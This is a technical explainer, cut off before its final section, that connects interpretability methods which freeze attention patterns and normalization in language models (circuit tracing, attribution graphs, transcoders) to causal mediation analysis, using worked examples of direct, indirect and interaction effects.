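# Direct and total effects in interpretability methods that hold parts of a network fixed

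## Explaining a network with parts held fixed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers today mainly study language models, which are networks that take in text and predict what comes next. These networks do an enormous amount of arithmetic for every word, and almost any part can influence any later part, so researchers often simplify by treating some part of the network as a constant. They run the model on a prompt, record the values that this part took, and then explain the output as if those values could not have been different.

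An explanation that holds parts of a network fixed can be exactly right, given the values of those parts, and still leave out the reason for the output. The reason may lie in how those parts got their values.

### One prediction, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A competent model continues it with "Sally".

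The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, a few hundred long in a small model and thousands long in a large one. This first vector, the embedding, is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and carries information between layers.

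The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information from one position to another. It contains attention heads that run in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feedforward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

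Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalizes it. In the standard version, for a vector $z$, this means computing

$$\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the numbers in $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ is their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The quantity $\sigma(z)$ is the normalization denominator. Some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead.

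After the last layer the model takes the residual stream at the final position, normalizes it once more, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, which turns them into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole prediction, leaving the normalization aside, as

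$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_n + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\,W_U$$

with $x_n$ the embedding of the last token. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and then summing. Each head and each MLP layer therefore makes its own separate addition to the logit of "Sally".

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head at position $i$ produces

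$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has settled once and for all, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight with which the head reads from $j$. For a given $i$ the weights sum to one, and together they make up the attention pattern. They come from a different matrix:

$$a_{i} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

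where $X$ stacks the residual stream vectors of all the positions up to $i$ and $d$ is the size of the head. In words, the head scores the current position (the query side) against each available position (the key side), and softmax turns the scores into weights.

A head's QK circuit, the computation around $W_{QK}$, determines which tokens the head attends to, and its OV circuit, around $W_{OV}$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call the two "completely separable", and they could see the separation in the errors of very small models. If a head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit matches "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and nothing in the head connects the preposition to the noun.

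Completing "Aunt Sally" requires two heads in different layers, a mechanism Elhage and colleagues worked out in a two-layer model. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information from that token, so the residual stream at "Sally" carries information about "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", a head in the second layer matches the current token against this copied information and puts most of its attention on "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies "Sally" forward and raises the logit for that token. Heads like this second one are called induction heads. When there is no match, they attend to the first token and do almost nothing. They also work on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

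The OV circuit here only copies whatever is at the attended position, so nearly everything of interest happens in the QK circuit.

### Intervening, attributing and freezing

An activation is any of a network's internal values, such as the output of a head. Intervening on an activation means overwriting it partway through a run and letting everything after it compute as usual. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the most common form in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that layer's output with the saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher repeats this for each of the other layers.

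The choice of the second prompt determines what such an experiment can find. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment will not reveal the parts of the model that deal with English or with locations. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure would instead locate the parts that deal with the prompt's language. Ablation, an older technique that sets the activation to zero, has no such control and disrupts every use the model makes of that activation.

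Attribution changes nothing in the run. It takes the output as it was and divides the credit among the components. The simplest case is direct logit attribution: take the vector that a head added to the residual stream at the last position, multiply it by the column of $W_U$ for "Sally", and the answer is the number of points that the head itself gave to "Sally". (The final normalization gets in the way here, and the usual solution is to treat its denominator as a constant.)

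The two techniques can give different results for the same component. Intervening on the first-layer head in the "Aunt Sally" mechanism would ruin the prediction, because the induction head depends on what that head writes. Yet the first-layer head's direct attribution could be close to zero, because it writes the important information at "Sally", while the prediction comes from the final "Aunt".

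Freezing part of a network means keeping it at the value it took on the original prompt, whatever else changes. One way is to cache the values from one run and force them on the next. The other way uses gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would respond to a small change in some earlier value, and software computes it by working backwards through every operation in the run. A stop-gradient, written `.detach()` in the PyTorch library, makes the software treat a value as a constant during this backward pass. The model's output stays the same, and only its attribution to earlier values changes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use stop-gradients to freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators, but leave the OV circuits attached so that influence can still flow through them.

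### Why researchers freeze parts

Freezing makes the remaining computation linear. If the weights $a_{ij}$ in the formula for a head are fixed numbers, the output is a weighted sum of vectors times a fixed matrix, so each position makes its own contribution and the contributions add up to the total. If the weights can change with the input, the residual stream enters the formula as query, key and content, with a softmax in between, and there is no longer one obvious way to attribute the output. Freezing the denominator in normalization makes that whole step linear too, up to a constant shift, because subtracting the mean is already linear.

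What goes wrong without freezing is clearest in work from a separate tradition, relevance propagation, which requires that the contributions of the inputs sum to the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed a popular attribution rule that multiplies each input by its gradient. In an attention head the sum comes out wrong by an amount that depends on how attention scores and content vary together. In the normalization step the result is much worse. The total shrinks by the factor

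$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so almost all of the credit vanishes. The reason is that normalization undoes any change of scale. Doubling the whole input leaves the output where it was, and the gradient duly reports that the input as a whole hardly matters.

Ali and colleagues fixed both problems by detaching the attention weights and the denominator. Their explanations then did better than existing methods on most of the tasks they tried, including tests that add or remove the supposedly relevant inputs and measure how the model responds. They also note that, as a result of detaching, the query side of the head receives a relevance of exactly zero. In the running example, the final "Aunt" gets no credit for directing the induction head to "Sally".

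In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the denominators and the attention patterns, as well as the nonlinear part of the MLP layers, in models from several families including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. This leaves one matrix for each input token. When each matrix is multiplied by its token's embedding and the results are added up, the sum matches the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary gradient, with nothing frozen, does not reproduce the output.

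But the matrices hold only for that one input. Golden states explicitly that the match fails even for inputs very close to it, and every new sequence needs a new set. The match is precise, but it gives very little information about what the model would have done with a slightly different prompt, which is usually what someone asking "why did it say that?" wants to know.

### The two-step approach

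*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* introduced the idea of taking attention patterns as given and explaining the rest. It studied tiny models, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and mostly ignored normalization. Elhage and colleagues present the freeze as a thought experiment in which the model runs once to collect every head's attention pattern, then runs again with each pattern replaced by the one from the first run. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

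Holding attention patterns fixed splits the problem of understanding a transformer into what the model does given its patterns and where those patterns come from. Elhage and colleagues worked on both. They used frozen patterns to measure how much it mattered in their two-layer model that some heads copy what other heads have already copied, and found that it mattered little. They noted that this result did not cover heads that influence where other heads attend, an effect the induction mechanism depends on. They also pointed out that someone who saw only the induction head's pattern would totally misunderstand what the first-layer head was for.

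The same method did not work on the MLP layers because their function is nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues later trained a more interpretable substitute for the MLPs, which let them draw attribution graphs, linear maps of influence for a single prompt. They kept the freeze on attention and normalization, credited it to the 2021 work, and called it "a standard approach". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the freeze to a model that takes images and text, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply it to image generators.

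The second step is less developed than the first. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs show what information moved between positions and "not why the model moved that information". Hanna and Ameisen describe the effects they compute as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and denominators, and say they ignore whatever contributed to those.

### What an exact explanation can omit

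To illustrate this limitation with invented numbers, suppose the induction head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Sally", and that full attention there would add 5 points to the logit for "Sally". The head's contribution from that position is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which is correct as an accounting of the logit.

If the first "Aunt" is changed to "Uncle", the text mentions an Uncle Sally and then asks about an aunt. With the attention pattern frozen, the head still reads from "Sally" with a weight of 0.9, and the predicted contribution stays at about 4.5. In the real model, the match is gone, so the attention moves to the first token and the contribution drops to nearly zero. The answer depended on the first "Aunt", but the explanation gave that word almost no credit because it only helped set the attention weight, which was held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method shows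 little about this prompt beyond the fact that "Sally" occurred earlier in the text.

A reader can fill in the rest of the "Aunt Sally" example by common sense, but this is harder when a model declines a request. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a refusal comes from a concept of toxicity or merely from the mention of certain demographic groups. If the difference lay in where the heads attended, an explanation that holds attention fixed could correctly trace the refusal's entire logit without answering that question. How much a method leaves out depends on which parts it freezes. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the paths between a cause and its effect, makes it possible to state this precisely.

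## Direct, indirect and total effects

Causal mediation analysis comes from epidemiology and statistics, where researchers often know that a cause has an effect and want to know how it produces it. In a classic example, doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely, so it may raise the risk by one route and lower it by another. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it measures the combined effect, which could be close to zero.

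Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses this case to explain why someone might want the direct effect alone. The pill's action on the blood is a stable biological fact, but the number of pregnancies it prevents depends on whether the women are married, among other things, so the total effect varies between populations. Pregnancy is the mediator, a variable on a causal path between the pill and the clots. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the pill, the logit to the clots, and an attention pattern to pregnancy, as one of many possible mediators. Freezing the attention pattern is like asking what the pill would do if it did not affect pregnancy.

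Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that direct and indirect effects are hard to separate in patients. They found that adjusting statistically for the mediator, then the most common method, can give biased estimates. Randomizing the exposure does not solve the problem. Even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn, researchers cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

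### Definitions

Let $a$ be the value of the cause that needs explaining, and $a'$ a baseline. $M(a)$ is the mediator's value under $a$, and $Y(a, m)$ is the outcome when the cause is $a$ and an intervention sets the mediator to $m$. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the outcome when the cause is $a$ but the mediator has the value it would have had under $a'$. This combination requires an intervention, because on its own the system produces only $Y(a, M(a))$ or $Y(a', M(a'))$.

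For a language model, $a$ is the prompt whose output someone wants to explain (researchers usually call it the clean prompt), $a'$ is a second prompt, and $Y$ is a score such as a logit.

The total effect lets everything respond:

$$\text{TE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a level $m$ that the researcher picks:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m)$$

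The natural direct effect fixes the mediator at whatever value it has under the baseline:

$$\text{NDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Consider a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at one aspirin a day is not zero. A doctor who plans to prescribe aspirin along with the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug will still work once the headache is removed needs the natural one.

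Indirect effects are harder to define. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect path, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct one. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had been on it. Any change in the patient's condition must then come from the aspirin. In symbols this is

$$Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

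and Pearl calls it the natural indirect effect.

### Interaction

In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they don't. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins are useless without the drug. The drug still works, because its whole effect comes from the interaction between the two.

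With a term for interaction, the sum comes out right for any model, linear or not:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PDE} + \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a))\big] - \text{PDE}$$

INT is how much the direct effect grows when the mediator takes its new value instead of its baseline value. The last three lines add up to the total effect because the other terms cancel. PDE and PIE stand for the pure direct effect and the pure indirect effect, which are Robins and Greenland's older names for what Pearl calls the natural direct and natural indirect effects.

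Authors define "natural indirect effect" differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that Pearl keeps the cause at its baseline value while the mediator changes, which gives PIE. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele keeps the cause at its new value instead, so his natural indirect effect is $Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which equals PIE + INT. It is safest to say "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity and to write out PIE + INT for VanderWeele's.

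Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the same distinction applies to activation patching. Denoising, which runs the baseline prompt with one activation pasted in from the clean prompt, measures PIE. Noising swaps the two prompts and measures PIE + INT. The Colosseum experiment replaces an MLP output with the one from the Louvre prompt, which is noising, so its result includes the interaction.

### Attention weight times value

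Attention heads are a likely source of interaction because their output is a product. Suppose a head reads from one position, and call the number of points that the content there would add to a logit at full attention its value. The head then adds attention weight × value. With invented numbers, let this be 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the clean prompt and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on the baseline prompt. There are four ways to combine the weights with the values:

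| | Value 10 (clean) | Value 2 (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention 0.9 (clean)** | 9 | 1.8 |
| **Attention 0.1 (baseline)** | 1 | 0.2 |

The model itself only ever produces the 9 and the 0.2. The other two entries require an intervention.

The total effect is 9 − 0.2 = 8.8. With the attention weight as the mediator, the pure direct effect is the difference along the bottom row, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The pure indirect effect is the difference in the right-hand column, 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The interaction is (9 − 1.8) − 0.8 = 6.4, which is also the change in weight times the change in value, 0.8 × 8. So nearly three quarters of the total effect requires both changes at once. The "natural indirect effect" is 1.6 by Pearl's definition and 8 by VanderWeele's.

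Freezing attention at its clean value gives a direct effect of 9 − 1.8 = 7.2, the difference along the top row. Freezing it at the baseline value gives 0.8. Both are direct effects of the same prompt change relative to the same mediator, but the first is nine times the second. Fixing the attention weight at 0.5 would give a controlled direct effect of 4.

Freezing attention recovers 7.2 of the 8.8 in the previous example, but it recovers nothing if the value is 10 in both runs and only the attention differs. The clean output is still 9 and the baseline output is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the total effect is 8. With attention frozen at either run's weight, the two runs are identical and the effect is 0, because the value doesn't change. This is essentially what happens in the "Aunt Sally" prompt when "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt".

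Even the pure direct effect (PDE) of 0.8 depends on attention. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's finer division, which splits the PDE into a controlled direct effect at some reference level and a "reference interaction". If the reference level is zero attention, the controlled direct effect in the example is zero, because content that receives no attention adds nothing. The full 0.8 is then reference interaction, and it exists only because the head placed a tenth of its attention on the position in the baseline prompt.

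### What freezing measures in general

Interpretability methods usually freeze a mediator at $M(a)$, its value on the explained prompt. To see what this measures for any mediator, add and subtract $Y(a', M(a))$ in the total effect:

$$\text{TE} = \big[Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a))\big] + \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of changing the prompt with the mediator frozen at $M(a)$. The right bracket is PIE. The frozen effect is therefore TE − PIE, or

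$$\text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

In the worked example, this is 0.8 + 6.4 = 7.2. The derivation doesn't rely on any property of attention, so it also applies to a normalization denominator, or to all the frozen parts of a network treated as one mediator.

Pearl proves the same identity in the form that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the frozen quantity the total natural direct effect, in contrast to the pure natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at its baseline value.

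Freezing thus leaves out the pure indirect effect and attributes the whole interaction to the paths that remain. In the example, the interaction is 6.4 points, which depend equally on the changes in attention and content. A frozen-attention explanation attributes all of these points to the content, and freezing the content instead would attribute them all to the attention. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but adding their results would count the interaction twice.

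Attribution methods often use just one prompt, which leaves their baseline implicit. The head's contribution of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points is its frozen effect relative to a baseline in which the content has a value of zero. Relative to that baseline, the pure indirect effect (PIE) is zero, because zero-value content adds nothing however much attention it gets. This is why frozen contributions can add up exactly to the output. But no real prompt is empty of content at every position, and when the baseline is a real prompt, there is usually a nonzero PIE that the frozen contributions omit.

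### Path-specific effects

A single mediator divides causal paths into those that pass through it and those that don't. Pearl extended the idea to any chosen set of paths. Links on the chosen paths carry the new value, and every other link carries the value it would have had under the baseline. The effect is the resulting change in the outcome. The researcher now freezes links between variables, so one variable can send its new value to some of the variables that depend on it and its baseline value to others.

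In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can measure such an effect. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Everything in the model except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so we have to calculate its direct effect as if the patient had taken AZT and its effect on antibiotics as if the patient had not.

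Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it must take different values along different paths. They prove that no set of experiments can determine the path-specific effect when there is such a variable. The corresponding question about painkillers is answerable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so never need two values at once.

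Their proof uses two imaginary populations. In both, two thirds of people have some condition when untreated and one third have it when treated. In the first population, treatment removes the condition from the two thirds who had it and gives it to the other third. In the second, a third lose the condition, a third have it either way, and a third never have it. Every experiment gives the same result in both populations, because an experimenter can observe each person either treated or untreated, but not both. The path-specific effect depends on both states of the same person, and it differs between the two populations.

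Some statisticians would rather not rely on nested expressions like $Y(a, M(a'))$. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops an account of direct effects that uses interventions instead. It agrees with the nested account except where there is a recanting witness.

Transformers contain many recanting witnesses. For example, an attention head reads the residual stream vector at "Sally" through both its QK circuit and its OV circuit. If a researcher changes the prompt and freezes the attention pattern, the OV circuit receives the vector's new value while the QK circuit, in effect, receives its old one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that this situation arises for every component, because the residual stream always carries earlier information around the component as well as into it.

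### Running the counterfactuals

With a neural network, researchers can run both versions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that nobody can learn what would have happened to a patient who took drug A if they had taken drug B instead, but researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention. Patching the baseline prompt's attention pattern into the clean run gives $Y(a, M(a'))$, and patching the other way gives $Y(a', M(a))$. These two results and the two ordinary runs are enough to compute every term in the decomposition for a single pair of prompts, with no statistical assumptions. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Path-specific effects take more bookkeeping, because different components that read the same vector need different copies of it, but they are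 computable even when there are many recanting witnesses.

Choosing the quantity and interpreting it remain difficult. Pearl quotes an American court on employment discrimination, which held that the question is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been the same. This is a natural direct effect. It excludes any influence of race on the employee's qualifications, because the employer is not on trial for that. A sociologist studying why a group has fewer jobs would need the total effect, and would be badly misled by the direct effect.

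For a language model, too, the right quantity depends on the question. PDE + INT may be the right one for finding which words supplied the content of an answer, given where the heads attended. But only the total effect can show whether the answer would have been different if the user had mentioned something else.

The mixed runs also need careful interpretation because they force a model to process one text with the attention pattern from another, a state that ordinary prompts may never produce. The output shows how the network behaves in that state, but it is less clear whether this describes anything the network does in normal use.

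### Mediation analysis in language models

Vig and colleagues were the first to apply this framework to the components of large language models, mainly GPT-2 in five sizes, in a study of gender bias. Their outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", these probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Because the ratios vary so much between sentences, Vig and colleagues divide each change by the baseline ratio, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

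They used neurons and attention as mediators. For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and intervened on the activations at the profession word. For attention, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and intervened on the attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

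Their direct effect for attention is therefore a frozen-attention effect, with the attention weights held at baseline. When they intervened on all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, so in those models most of the response to the pronoun came through changes in the attention weights. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the indirect effect of intervening on all of them. Among the three most influential heads, one attended to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person.

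Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects through attention added up to approximately the total, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. To check this, they compared the effect of switching a head's attention after changing the pronoun with the effect of the same switch before changing it. The two effects are equal if the pronoun change and the attention switch don't interact. Across all heads and examples, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through zero, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. There was therefore little interaction on average, though individual cases varied a fair amount. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the prompts, which differed by a single pronoun.

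Because there is no interaction, freezing attention at its clean value gives about the same answer as freezing it at its baseline value. Both still omit the pure indirect effect, which was the larger part of the total effect in four of these five models.

Unlike the effects of the attention heads, those of the neurons were not additive. Swapping all the neurons at once reproduces the total effect by definition, and this averaged 112.3 in GPT-2 small. The effects of swapping them one at a time summed to 4.0. Nearly all of the effect depended on neurons changing together, so additivity across attention heads is little evidence of additivity across other mediators in the same model.

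The amount of interaction also depends on how one measures the outcome. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied whether models can tell when a statement about two people holds for each of them separately. They replaced the proportional differences of Vig and colleagues with log odds ratios, and redefined the effects so that direct and indirect always sum to the total. Any interaction on the new scale is therefore counted as part of one effect or the other.

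Sometimes, though, a change of scale does remove the interaction. If the four outputs of the head in the worked example, 9, 1.8, 1 and 0.2, were probability ratios, we could take their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the interaction would become exactly zero. The total effect would be log 45, made up of a pure direct effect of log 5 and a pure indirect effect of log 9. Freezing attention at its clean value would then miss 58% of the total effect, compared with 18% on the original scale, although the network and both prompts are the same.

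## Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, explains a single prediction with a graph. Most nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that a person can often name, and the edges show how much each node adds to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues made these edges exact by freezing everything nonlinear between the features, including every attention pattern in the model. Each edge is therefore a direct effect with these mediators held fixed.

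### Replacing the MLP layers

Single neurons make poor nodes, because most of them respond to several unrelated things and are seldom exactly zero. Circuit tracing uses a transcoder instead, a second and much wider network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. In the basic version, which Hanna and Ameisen use, the transcoder takes the MLP's input $h$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

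Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training pushes the output towards the real MLP's output and most of $z$ towards zero, so only a few features are active on any token. A feature's encoder vector is its row of $W_{enc}$ and determines what activates it. Its decoder vector is its column of $W_{dec}$ and is what the feature writes to the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the reconstructed MLP output are

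$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. A feature's pre-activation is the input to this function.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produce a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in layer 1. This may hide a real interaction, since only the longer graph contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other.

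The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. If the transcoder simply takes over from the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stays the same on half of a set of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the model was wrong or very confident.)

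### Making the copy exact

A copy that matches the model half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The copy's activations and logits then match the original's exactly.

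This match holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a point, where the approximation is close to the curve nearby and diverges further away. The match on the original prompt is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the copy works the way the model does. They test that separately by perturbing features.

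The only nonlinear steps left in the copy are the features' own thresholds.

### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Take a source feature $s$ at position $c_s$, with its encoder in layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $c_t$ and layer $\ell_t$. The edge between them is

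$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream at the source. Software computes it by backpropagating from the target with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.

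What remains after the stop-gradients is a sum over paths. A path from source to target goes up one layer at a time, and at each layer it either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head to a later position. Leaving aside the fixed rescaling from normalization,

$$J = \sum_{p}\ \prod_{i}\ \pi_i$$

where $p$ runs over the paths and $\pi_i$ is the step at layer $i$. A residual step changes nothing, so its $\pi_i$ is the identity. A step through head $h$ multiplies by that head's OV matrix and by $\alpha^h$, the attention weight between the two positions.

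Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source feature has an activation of 2 and can reach a target through either of two heads. One head has an attention weight of 0.6 and an OV circuit that turns each unit of the source into 5 units for the target. The other has an attention weight of 0.1 and an OV factor of 10. The edge weight is 2 × 0.6 × 5 + 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 8. Both attention weights affect this result, but the graph doesn't show what determined them.

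The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

This is because $h_t$ is the dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream at the target's position. That stream is the sum of what embeddings, features and error terms have written there, directly or through attention heads. With the attention weights fixed, each of these sources adds a separate term to $h_t$, and each has a node in the graph. If the transcoders have bias terms, there is also a constant left over. The same calculation works for a logit, with a column of the unembedding matrix in place of the encoder vector.

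One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges at once. Earlier methods deleted active features one at a time, which takes a separate run of the model for each feature, or approximated the result with gradients. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public implementation of the faster method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen used it on Qwen-3 models, limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Each graph took between a few seconds and two minutes.

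Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already frozen attention in this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They also used the OV circuit without a particular prompt, by carrying a target's encoder vector backwards through one head and comparing the result with the token embeddings. This shows which tokens would activate the target most if the head moved their information, but not whether the head would attend to them, which depends on its QK circuit.

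### Paths that reappear and paths that don't

The stop-gradients on the MLPs and on attention have different consequences. If a source feature affects a target by changing the output of an MLP layer between them, the edge from source to target omits that effect. But the graph has nodes for that MLP's features, so the effect appears as a path through them, except for the part that runs through reconstruction errors. The graph has no nodes for attention patterns, so it completely omits any effect a feature has by changing a pattern.

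This also limits what the graph can say about total effects. Ameisen and colleagues summarize a node's importance by combining all the paths from it to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the combined influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

in which $A^2$ covers the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. They then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges five-hundredfold.

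The sum in $B$ includes indirect effects through other features, but it is not a total effect, because all of its paths use the frozen attention weights and so omit effects that work by changing attention. The rescaling also divides each node's entire input among the nodes in the graph, leaving no share for whatever determined the attention weights. A word that matters mainly by directing attention will rank near the bottom, and pruning may remove it.

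### The acronym graph

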